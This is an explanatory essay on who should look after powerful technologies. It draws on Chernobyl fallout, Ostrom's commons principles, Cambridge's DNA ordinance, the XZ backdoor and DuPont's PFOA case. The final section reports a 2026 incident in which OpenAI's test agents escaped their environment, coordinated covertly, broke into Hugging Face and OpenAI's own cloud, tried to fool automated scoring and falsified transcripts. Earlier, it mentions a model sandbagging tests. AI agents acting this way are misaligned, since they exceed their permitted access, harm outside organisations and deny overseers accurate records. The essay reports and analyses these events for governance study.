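After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, officials applied a theory that was sound for clay soils to the peaty hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The accident had spread radioactive iodine and caesium over parts of Britain, but measurements in May suggested that the problem would soon fade. The iodine was decaying, and scientists expected the caesium to stick to clay particles, which would keep it out of the grass. However, *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident* explains that both the studies and the advice to the agriculture ministry were based on lowland farms, where soils contain plenty of clay and little organic matter. In the peaty uplands, the caesium stayed mobile, passed into the grass and reached the sheep.

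On 13 May the ministry found 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, 50% above the official limit. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales for three weeks. Restrictions across the UK affected about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, a fifth of the national flock, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

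The three-week restrictions lasted for years. edie's *Chernobyl fall-out will affect Europe for far longer than expected* reported that 389 upland farms with about 232,000 sheep were still under restriction in 2000. By then, scientists had found that contamination of plants, water and young fish, which had at first halved every one to four years, was taking six to 30 years to halve. They had also learned that caesium fixed in the ground could come loose again.

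Brian Wynne, a sociologist who studied the farmers' response, found that officials had also disregarded the farmers' knowledge of their land and animals. His *Misunderstood misunderstanding* argues that people's acceptance of scientific advice depends mainly on how much they trust the institutions that give it. False certainty can destroy that trust. *The science of the lambs*, a later account of the case, quotes a farmers' union representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

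The government defended its record in a parliamentary answer of February 1988, saying that officials had been careful to avoid premature predictions while research on the uplands continued (Hansard, 1988). It also rejected a claim about caesium in a landowners' association report, saying that the claim relied on a US study of silty soil that was irrelevant to Britain's upland peat. This objection was fair, but it applied equally to the advice the ministry had received in 1986.

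The farmers knew what the ground was like and where their animals grazed, which was enough to question an assumption about soil. They could not have corrected everything, because nobody can see or smell caesium and they had no more experience than the scientists of how long it would stay in sheep. A custodian could get local knowledge like this just by telling people what a forecast assumes and asking whether it is true where they live.

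### When do more people know more?

A custodian who consults many people has to combine their answers somehow. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 when a majority vote is a good way to do it. Suppose that a question has one right answer and one wrong one, that each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and that they decide independently. With an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is:

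P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose those *k* voters. If three voters are each right 55% of the time, all three are right about 17% of the time and exactly two are right about 41% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 57% of the time, slightly more often than any one voter. This advantage grows with the size of the group.

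| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The last column shows why the theorem doesn't justify trusting crowds in general. If each person is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, a large enough crowd is almost certain to choose the wrong answer. This can easily happen when people know little about a new technology, for example when most of them judge it by the same misleading film or advertisement.

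The voters' independence matters just as much. If 51 of the 101 voters take their answer from the same newspaper, the majority's answer is the newspaper's, and the other 50 votes make no difference. Likewise, a panel of expert advisers who had all relied on lowland soil studies in 1986 would have agreed with one another about the fells and all been wrong. The theorem also requires a question with a right answer, and there may not be one when the public is consulted on the rules an AI model should follow.

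Voting can hide what only a few members of a group know, even if the group as a whole is well informed. Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. Someone who has 1,000 conversations a year has less than a 10% chance of seeing the fault in that time, so most users in a poll would truthfully say they had seen nothing wrong. Yet 100,000 such users would together see it about 10,000 times a year. A custodian who relied on the poll would conclude that the chatbot was safe, but could learn of the fault by collecting reports from the users who saw it. Those reports depend on users recognising dangerous advice when they get it.

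### What users of AI can and cannot see

Balinese farmers were well placed to learn from experience because they planted season after season, saw within months how the crop had done, and suffered most of the consequences of a bad schedule themselves. In Cumbria the damage was also local, but the farmers had no earlier fallout to learn from and could not see the contamination without instruments. Local knowledge also depends on people staying to learn it and pass it on, and Lorenzen and Lorenzen (2010) found that younger, better-educated Balinese tend to take regular work away from the farm.

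Applying the same conditions to AI separates faults that users are well placed to find from faults that they will probably miss.

| Fault in an AI system | Do users meet it repeatedly? | Can they recognise it? | Is the harm mostly local? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unnatural use of their language | Yes | Yes, if they speak it well | Yes |
| Advice that ignores local law, custom or working practice | Yes | Usually, if they know the setting | Mostly |
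| A plausible error in an unfamiliar subject | Yes | Often not | It varies |
| A dangerous ability that ordinary requests do not bring out | No | No | No |
| Rare behaviour that causes a catastrophe | No | Perhaps only afterwards | No |

Current research on participation in AI mostly concerns the upper part of this table. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) revive a Scandinavian tradition that began in the 1970s, when trade unions and researchers worked together to give employees a say in how their workplaces adopted computers. They developed their approach in a group that began meeting in autumn 2024, and they illustrate it with five case studies from schools, creative work, online knowledge, farming and manufacturing.

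All five case studies concern systems that developers build on top of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model. Training one can cost more than a billion dollars, and Elmqvist and colleagues think no community could realistically take part in the training. They expect participation to work best when someone adapts a model to a particular field, because people who work in that field know what the data should contain and how the tool fits into their working day. The case studies are illustrations, so they are better evidence that users have something to contribute than of how many faults users would catch.

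Some of the earlier work they review points to the same conclusion. One project relied on contributors without formal training to help build translation systems for more than 30 African languages, a task on which fluent speakers can correct distant engineers. In another, researchers designed a language model with journalists and found tensions between a general-purpose model and the journalists' professional practices. Other studies in the review suggest that developers waste much of what participants know. Delgado and colleagues analysed published projects, interviewed AI practitioners and found that most participation comes after developers have made the main design decisions. Corbett and colleagues found that most projects inform or consult people without giving them control. Participants who arrive after the design is fixed can only comment on it, whereas a farmer in Bali could act on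 what he knew by helping to set the schedule.

Users can tell a custodian much less about hidden capabilities. They see a model's answers, and an answer to an ordinary request may give no sign of what the model could do with expert prompting, better tools or access to other computers. If GPT-6 Astra can underperform on OpenAI's own tests without being detected, a customer who asks it for help with a spreadsheet is unlikely to notice underperformance either. Users do discover capabilities that developers missed, because millions of them try things that no test included, but someone who finds that a model can help them attack a power station has good reason not to report it.

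Rare catastrophes are even harder for users to detect. Suppose that a model behaves disastrously once in 10 billion conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce that behaviour about every 100 days, yet a typical user would never encounter it. If small, harmless versions of the behaviour came first, users might report them and give the custodian time to act. But if the first case were itself the disaster, users would have had only reassuring experiences before it, and a vote among them would make the model look safer than it is.

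Who holds the technology also affects how easily anyone can combine users' knowledge. A company that runs a model on its own computers can gather complaints and, if its privacy rules allow, search records of conversations for the same fault. However, it may have commercial reasons to keep its findings quiet. People can examine and adapt their own copies of an open-weight model, so they may learn more about it individually, but no single holder receives all their reports. Bali's subaks solved a similar problem by meeting regularly with neighbours whose fields their decisions affected. But most users of an AI model have never met, and many of the people it could harm do not use it.

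## How well do communities govern powerful technologies?

Bali's rice farmers manage their water mostly without a government or company in charge. Until the 1980s many scholars assumed that the users of a common resource could not organise themselves, as Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás recount in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). Those scholars often recommended state or private ownership of shared forests, fisheries and pastures.

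### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's answer

The best-known argument against community governance of shared resources is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who imagined a pasture open to everyone. To use invented figures, suppose ten herders share it and one more cow earns its owner $100 but costs the group $150 in lost grazing. The owner bears only a tenth of the loss, or $15, so the cow leaves him $85 better off and the group $50 worse off. Every herder reasons the same way, and together they ruin the pasture. Hardin's argument seemed to leave only two remedies, private ownership and coercion from outside.

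The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that Hardin had described a pasture without rules. As Garrido-Merchán explains in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she distinguished open access, where anyone may take what they like, from a resource that a defined group holds under its own rules. If the ten herders agreed on a $100 fine for adding a cow, the extra cow would cost its owner $115 and earn him $100. They would still have to notice the cow and collect the fine. Ostrom studied how real communities do this in fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some of which have lasted for centuries. The successful ones had no specific rule in common, but they tended to share eight general features, which she called design principles.

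| Ostrom's principle | What it would require of a shared AI model |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | A list of members, and agreement on what they share: the weights, the data, the computers or all of these |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions and members' contributions | Limits on use that match the computing power available, with heavy users giving more money, data or work |
| 3. Collective choice | A say for most of the people affected in changing the safeguards and the rules of use |
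| 4. Monitoring | Auditors, answerable to the members, who check both how people use the model and how it behaves |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | A warning for a first offence, then reduced access, suspension and expulsion |
| 6. Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | A panel that can hear, for example, a member whose recordings someone has misused |
| 7. Freedom to organise | Laws that let the group own the model and enforce its licence |
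| 8. Nested layers | Local groups that adapt the model, within a federation that maintains it and handles dangers no single group can |

A group that published its model's weights would give up the first and fifth principles at once.

Unlike a pasture, a model also doesn't wear out with use. Garrido-Merchán, following later work by Hess and Ostrom, points out that the computers and the labour of the people who maintain the data and software can still run short. But the main worry about frontier models is harm to outsiders, which resembles pollution more than overgrazing. Cox and colleagues think these two kinds of problem will probably need different arrangements.

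### Testing the principles

Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's principles and scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Much of the criticism came from the nine purely theoretical papers, which averaged only 2.33. Studies that never mentioned the principles scored at least as high as those that set out to assess them, which makes it less likely that the support came from bias among Ostrom's admirers.

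They also coded 77 cases as successes or failures of long-term management where the evidence allowed. They split some of the principles in two and counted how often success coincided with each condition. The counts below come from their data.

| Condition | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear limits to the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
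| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors answer to the users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap local dispute resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government respects the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
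| Nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The strongest association is with monitors who answer to the users. The weakest is with nested layers, which is unfortunate because governing a technology with worldwide effects would depend heavily on them.

These figures do not prove that the principles cause success. A community may stop holding meetings because its forest is already failing. Communities can also do more when their forests are failing. In a study of 95 Indian forests, Agrawal and Chhatre found that villages with guards had worse forests, and suggested that villagers hired guards when their forests were in trouble. Many case studies also did not cover every principle, which is why the totals in the table vary so much.

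Cox and colleagues counted a community as successful if it looked after its own resource, so their figures don't measure harm to anyone else. They were also unsure whether the principles apply on a larger scale. Their review cites Singleton and Taylor, who thought Ostrom's successful groups worked because each was a "community of mutually vulnerable actors". A farmer who steals water has to live beside the neighbours he stole it from, but a chatbot's users don't have to live beside the people they harm.

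### What communities hold of AI today

Garrido-Merchán uses the eight principles to map the parts of AI that communities already govern. He rates how developed these arrangements are on a four-point scale, which he calls "a map, not a measurement", and finds them most developed for data. In a data cooperative, members pool their personal data, vote on its use and share the proceeds, much as credit union members do with savings. Volunteers for Common Voice have recorded speech in many languages and put it in the public domain.

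Communities have much less control over computing power. American and European programmes offer researchers and firms access to pools of publicly funded computers, but administrators decide who qualifies. Hospitals can avoid part of the problem through federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own patients' records and sends out only the resulting changes to the model. But they may still have little say over what the model is for.

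The main example of a collectively built model is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that an open scientific collaboration called BigScience released in 2022. BigScience trained it on a supercomputer provided by a public body and published it under a licence that restricts harmful uses. Garrido-Merchán lists enforcing such licences as an open problem, and he rates graduated sanctions as the least developed of the functions he assesses. He argues that arrangements covering several layers last longer than those covering only one. This is plausible, since a group with data but no computers depends on whoever has the computers, but he does not compare how long the two kinds of arrangement last. Only a few companies and states still have the computing power needed for a frontier model.

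### Cambridge halts an experiment

A community can also govern a technology that somebody else holds. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped researchers at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from experimenting with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had already postponed some of this work in 1974 because they feared creating dangerous microbes. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the American agency that funds much medical research, issued safety guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4.

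When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, it announced a public meeting about the plan in a newspaper's classified advertisements, without mentioning recombinant DNA, according to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025). Few people came. In June a local weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and a secretary showed the article to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

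The council held crowded hearings on 23 June and 7 July, then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, a 1976 account from a group of left-wing scientists, the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments, while Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work. The council later extended the moratorium for another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

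The council also asked for a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, explained its composition in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones in dispute and it would be hard to find any without a fixed opinion. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Instead, he chose residents from different parts of the city, including a nun, a structural engineer and a former mayor. The board also had a specialist in infectious diseases and a public health nurse, and the city's health commissioner was its first chair, so it was not entirely lay. Its members could hire consultants, inspect laboratory plans and request reports from both universities.

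The members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides like a jury, according to the local news site Cambridge Day. In December they recommended unanimously that the research go ahead under conditions. The council adopted the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none on 7 February. It made the NIH guidelines binding and added the following requirements:

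- Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train all their staff and test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- P3 experiments had to use microbes weakened enough to meet a specified standard of biological containment.
- Universities had to check whether the microbes were surviving in laboratory workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
- Each university's own safety committee had to include a community representative approved by a city board.
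- A new city biohazards committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their premises.

The ordinance also banned the most dangerous class of experiments. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the panel, which is good evidence that the process was fair. The case is weaker evidence on whether lay people can recognise a real danger, because scientists came to regard the technique as safe and nobody can tell whether the extra conditions prevented anything.

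The city's caution made work harder for researchers. Harvard biologists borrowed bench space at MIT and in New York while they waited for their own laboratory. The chemist Walter Gilbert took some of his gene-cloning work to a British biological warfare laboratory, so the rules changed where he did those experiments but did not stop them. The city also became less attentive. By 1979 its biohazards committee had lost too many members to function, and in 1980 officials learned that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules.

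They found out because Biogen, a biotechnology company, wanted to open a laboratory in the city. It helped revive the rules because it preferred strict regulation it understood to the uncertainty in neighbouring towns. In 1982 one of its technicians poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink. By then the city had a regulator to ask questions, and Biogen's president was soon taking samples from the drains.

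Cambridge had this power because the laboratories were in the city and used its sewers. But an escaped microbe would not have stopped at the city limits. When a reporter asked about local residents, the head of Harvard's biohazards committee said that "we might as well be talking about the world". An AI company can serve Cambridge from computers in another state, so a similar vote by the city would protect it much less.

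### Who speaks for a language?

Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, has much more direct custody of its technology. It built speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language, using its own data and hardware. It first sought the support of elders and recorded their voices, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. A public campaign then collected 310 hours of speech from about 2,500 people in ten days. Kostakis and Tympas add in *AI as commons* (2025) that Te Hiku bought its processors at half price and trained the model locally with open-source tools. The system is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026).

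Te Hiku controls access through a *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, licence. Developers who want to connect their programs to Te Hiku's language tools must sign a legally binding agreement, and may not use the tools for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building their own collections of Māori text and speech (Kukutai, 2024). The licence gives Te Hiku the boundaries that Ostrom's first principle requires, but it doesn't bind companies that gather Māori speech from public websites without signing it.

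The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) state the general idea behind such licences. Carroll and colleagues set them out in 2020 to complement the earlier FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, but which do not specify who decides how the data is used. Under CARE, a people has a collective say over data about it, even if each person recorded has consented. A community may therefore have good reason to withhold data that an open-source programmer would want to publish.

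Someone still has to exercise that collective authority, and a licence does not determine who should. Different groups could reasonably claim to speak for te reo Māori. Keegan, a New Zealand researcher who has built a synthetic Māori voice, decided that his university should not hold that authority. He is discussing the voice's guardianship with three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, and has declined to release the model publicly.

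These projects depend partly on outsiders. A Wellington company donated a year of hosting for Keegan's model. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, credits a Māori treaty claim over 4G radio frequencies with funding Te Hiku's speech research. *Teaching the machines to speak*, in Indigenous Business Review, reports that a government ministry pays for Te Hiku's larger language platform. Te Hiku is still well placed to be cautious, because misuse of its recordings would mostly hurt the people who made them.

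### A thousand people write the rules

A general-purpose chatbot has no such natural community, so its maker has to decide whom to ask. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked around 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. They chose a sample that roughly matched the American public in age, sex, income and region. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers.

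Participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people propose statements and vote on other people's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis grouped people who voted alike, which let the organisers look for statements that different groups supported. The organisers removed duplicates and turned the popular statements into principles for a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

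Anthropic then trained two small models, one on each constitution. They did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who chatted with them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The publicly guided model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The experiment showed that public input need not make a model less capable. However, it involved only one country and one round of training, and the organisers' editing also shaped the principles.

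The participants never had custody, because Anthropic decided what to do with the result. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge its models' answers and changed some of its rules in response. Both companies could have ignored what people told them, so neither case met Ostrom's third principle, that the people affected can change the rules.

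### A village votes on the ocean

A binding vote can go wrong too. In 2011 villagers in Old Massett, in the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii, voted to lend about C$2.5 million to a project to add iron to the ocean, which can make plankton bloom. Many of them depended on salmon, whose numbers had fallen. The village-owned Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation hoped to feed young salmon with the plankton and sell carbon credits for the carbon dioxide the bloom absorbed. In 2012 it released around 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust into the Pacific west of the islands.

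The villagers had a strong claim to decide about their own money and fishery, but a much weaker claim to decide for everyone who used the ocean. The Council of the Haida Nation, which represents all Haida people, opposed the release. Its president, Guujaaw, said that the villagers had voted for what they were told was a salmon project, and would have refused if they had known about the possible harms and the international rules against the release. If he was right, the vote was not an informed decision even for the village itself, because the people asking for approval controlled the information.

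Satellites recorded a large plankton bloom, and the project's supporters credited it with big salmon catches the following year. Salmon numbers vary too much for a single release to show whether they were right. Researchers also did not establish that the release caused lasting damage. The village had little reason to be careful, because it would have kept much of any profit, while any damage could have spread through waters many other people used.

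Canadian officials searched the company's offices in 2013. The states that belong to the London Convention and Protocol, the treaties on dumping waste at sea, could respond only after the iron was in the sea. They expressed grave concern, and in October 2013 the parties to the Protocol agreed on an amendment to regulate such projects.

### One volunteer and millions of servers

Volunteers can also end up responsible for technology that far more people depend on than they expected. XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files, is included in most versions of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. For years one unpaid programmer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work of maintaining XZ Utils.

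In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful improvements. The next year several other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. He replied that the program was an unpaid hobby and that he had been struggling with his mental health. He gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, and by 2023 Jia Tan could publish new versions. Investigators later suspected that the complaining accounts were part of the same operation, so the pressure Collin thought was coming from his users probably came from an attacker.

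In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions containing a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a particular secret key take over a server through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. Jia Tan hid the harmful code in files that looked like test data and put the instructions that activated it only in the packaged releases, where people reading the project's public code would not see them.

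Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer working on a different program, noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March, before the backdoor had reached the stable versions of the main Linux systems. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

Linux's many users and the companies that sold it had good reason to want XZ Utils checked, but they had left most of the work to one man. In Ostrom's terms, they took the benefits without contributing, and the project's only monitors were the people who ran it, one of whom was the attacker. Public code helped Freund find the cause once he started looking, but by then the compromised versions had been available for about five weeks.

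## How have companies behaved as custodians?

A software company with paying customers could have hired a team to do the work that fell to Lasse Collin on XZ Utils. Powerful technologies are expensive to look after, and investors will pay for the upkeep if they expect a return. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, the largest on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

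### The case for a company

Companies can attract skilled staff with money and move them quickly to where they are needed. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic began moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outside inspectors would need a long time to learn those systems well enough to do the same.

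Customers who stop trusting a company can take their business to a rival, which citizens cannot do with a ministry. A well-known company also has a reputation to protect. If it harms people, courts can make it hand over its documents and pay damages. Nobody can sue "Jia Tan", the maintainer who put a backdoor in the open-source software XZ Utils, because that person has never been identified.

These pressures work only if outsiders know about the harm. The company usually learns of a danger first, because it runs the tests and keeps the records, and it may lose sales or face lawsuits if it tells anyone. Shavell's argument concerned companies too poor to pay for the damage they do, but a rich company may also escape much of the cost by paying late or never.

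Suppose a company's product will do $100 million of damage, and the company discounts future payments at 10% a year, so paying $110 in a year is equivalent to paying $100 today. If it reports the danger and pays in five years, the damages cost it about $62 million in today's money. If it keeps quiet, with a 50% chance of never paying and a 50% chance of paying in 20 years, the expected cost falls to about $7 million. A company that cared only about money would then not spend even $10 million to prevent the damage.

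### What DuPont knew about C8

The chemical company DuPont began using PFOA, also called C8, in 1951 to make Teflon-related products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. PFOA is one of the PFAS, synthetic chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in the body. American law requires manufacturers to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk.

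In 1981 DuPont found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers, at least one of whom had passed it to her fetus, according to EPA (2004). By the mid-1980s the company had detected it in public water supplies near one of its plants. According to EPA (2013), DuPont knew in 1987, and confirmed in 1988 and 1991, that drinking water in nearby homes exceeded the company's own guideline of one part per billion. DuPont did not report the blood tests or the water results to the EPA. When the agency asked in 1997 for all "known toxicological information" about PFOA, DuPont left the 1981 blood tests out of its reply.

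The secret came out through a farming family's lawsuit. In 1984 the family sold land to DuPont, which used it as a dump for waste from the plant. *The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009) reports that the family blamed chemicals from the dump for illness at home and the deaths of almost 300 cattle, but did not know which chemicals were involved.

DuPont settled with the family confidentially in 2001. Robert Bilott, a lawyer for local residents, had obtained internal company documents through litigation, and he sent copies to the EPA on 6 March 2001, almost 20 years after the blood tests. Until then, the agency had seen evidence only from laboratory animals that PFOA could pass from mother to fetus.

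The EPA began its case in 2004. The law allowed a penalty for each day a company failed to report, but the agency could not be sure of collecting it. The possible outcomes for the failure to report the blood tests alone were as follows.

| If the judge decided that | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| The full daily penalty applied for the whole period | $183.8 million |
| Only the five years before the complaint counted | $16.6 million |
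| The silence had not directly disrupted the EPA's work | $6.1 million |
| The EPA had brought the case too late | Nothing |

DuPont said it had already submitted similar animal data and that the blood tests only confirmed those data. The EPA expected to win on the main points, but it had weakened its case on the drinking water. In the 1990s, it had let companies settle past failures to report, under terms so confusing that the judge could not understand them.

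In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million, including a $10.25 million fine, without admitting liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. An EPA official called this the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained. But the fine was less than 6% of the maximum for just the first of the eight alleged violations, which concerned blood tests. The five-year limit would have made withholding data for many years less expensive than the daily penalty suggests.

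### What the health study found

The residents got more from DuPont than the regulator did. Thirteen of them began a class action in 2001, and in November 2004 DuPont agreed to a settlement worth $107 million. The company had to provide equipment to filter PFOA from the water of six districts. The settlement also created a panel of three epidemiologists and led to a health study of the whole affected population.

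The C8 Health Project enrolled 69,030 people in 2005 and 2006. Each could earn $400 for completing a questionnaire and giving blood, and staff checked selected diagnoses against medical records. *Serum Perfluorinated Compound Concentration and Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder in Children* estimates that around 80% of current residents took part. Participants did not know their own exposure when they enrolled, so the most exposed people were less likely to report more illness because they expected it. Their average blood level of PFOA was about six times that of the general American population.

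The C8 Science Panel had to decide whether PFOA had a "probable link" with each disease, which it explains as a connection that is more likely than not among the people in the class action. By 2012 it had found probable links with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, high cholesterol, ulcerative colitis and high blood pressure in pregnancy (Steenland, 2020, *Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health*). The panel found no link with 19 other types of cancer, according to Claims Journal (2012), and a lawyer for the residents said the results could oblige DuPont to spend up to $235 million on medical monitoring. The study lacked a group of unexposed people comparable to the general population, so the panel had to compare residents with high exposure to those with low exposure.

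In 1981, DuPont had only early evidence about PFOA, a chemical that nobody fully understood, and did not know what the panel would conclude 31 years later. But by withholding that evidence, it delayed research that might have helped everyone, including DuPont, understand how dangerous the chemical was.

Shapira and Zingales conclude in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017) that DuPont's decision to pollute was probably rational. Using company documents that came out in trials, they estimate that polluting was the better choice for shareholders at the time, even if preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage to health. Litigation failed to deter the pollution mainly because so much time passed between the pollution and the payment. Regulation and reputation failed too, and one common reason was that DuPont controlled most of the information.

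Other PFAS manufacturers were also slow to disclose what they knew. Researchers at 3M had found PFOA and a related chemical in fish by the 1970s, according to *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*. But *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) dates public knowledge of the chemicals' toxicity only to the late 1990s. These cases cannot show how often companies hide dangers, because a company that reports a danger promptly rarely causes a scandal that researchers would study.

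### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI wanted to measure how well they could hack, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. It meant to keep them off the open internet, but they got out of the test environment.

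| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and others reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which staff trace to agents using the message board. They decide not to stop the test |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and stopped an intrusion by AI agents |
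| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert. The same day, agents gain administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility publicly |

Hugging Face, the victim, told the public about the attack before OpenAI, the custodian, knew what had happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack of many thousands of actions, but the company could not tell whose model was behind it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they had already been cancelled.

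OpenAI's silence before 20 July, unlike DuPont's, was due to ignorance, and it admitted responsibility the day after it found the evidence. However, it had missed the warnings in May and June, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported from the company's technical report of 26 August. In that report, OpenAI also disclosed that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. It made this damaging admission after Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena that week and attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve documents.

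The report was less open in other ways. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report omitted the specific instructions OpenAI had given the agents and contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's account.

OpenAI also let three outside reviewers, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's first announcement (2026) had said that they were trying to steal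 the answers to their test. The reviewers also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, so a custodian cannot always trust its own records of what a model did.

The reviewers were not paid, but they received about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's own investigation. It could also remove any non-public information from the text. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

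A more serious limitation is that METR could examine the incident only because OpenAI had invited it. METR stood by its findings, but acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason for this concern. METR has also called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and expects that these investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

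### Other companies' incidents

Anthropic, Meta and Google soon disclosed that their models had also broken into real organisations during tests. The details below come from KTVU's list.

| Company | What its models did | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | Anthropic announced it on 30 July after reviewing 141,000 test runs |
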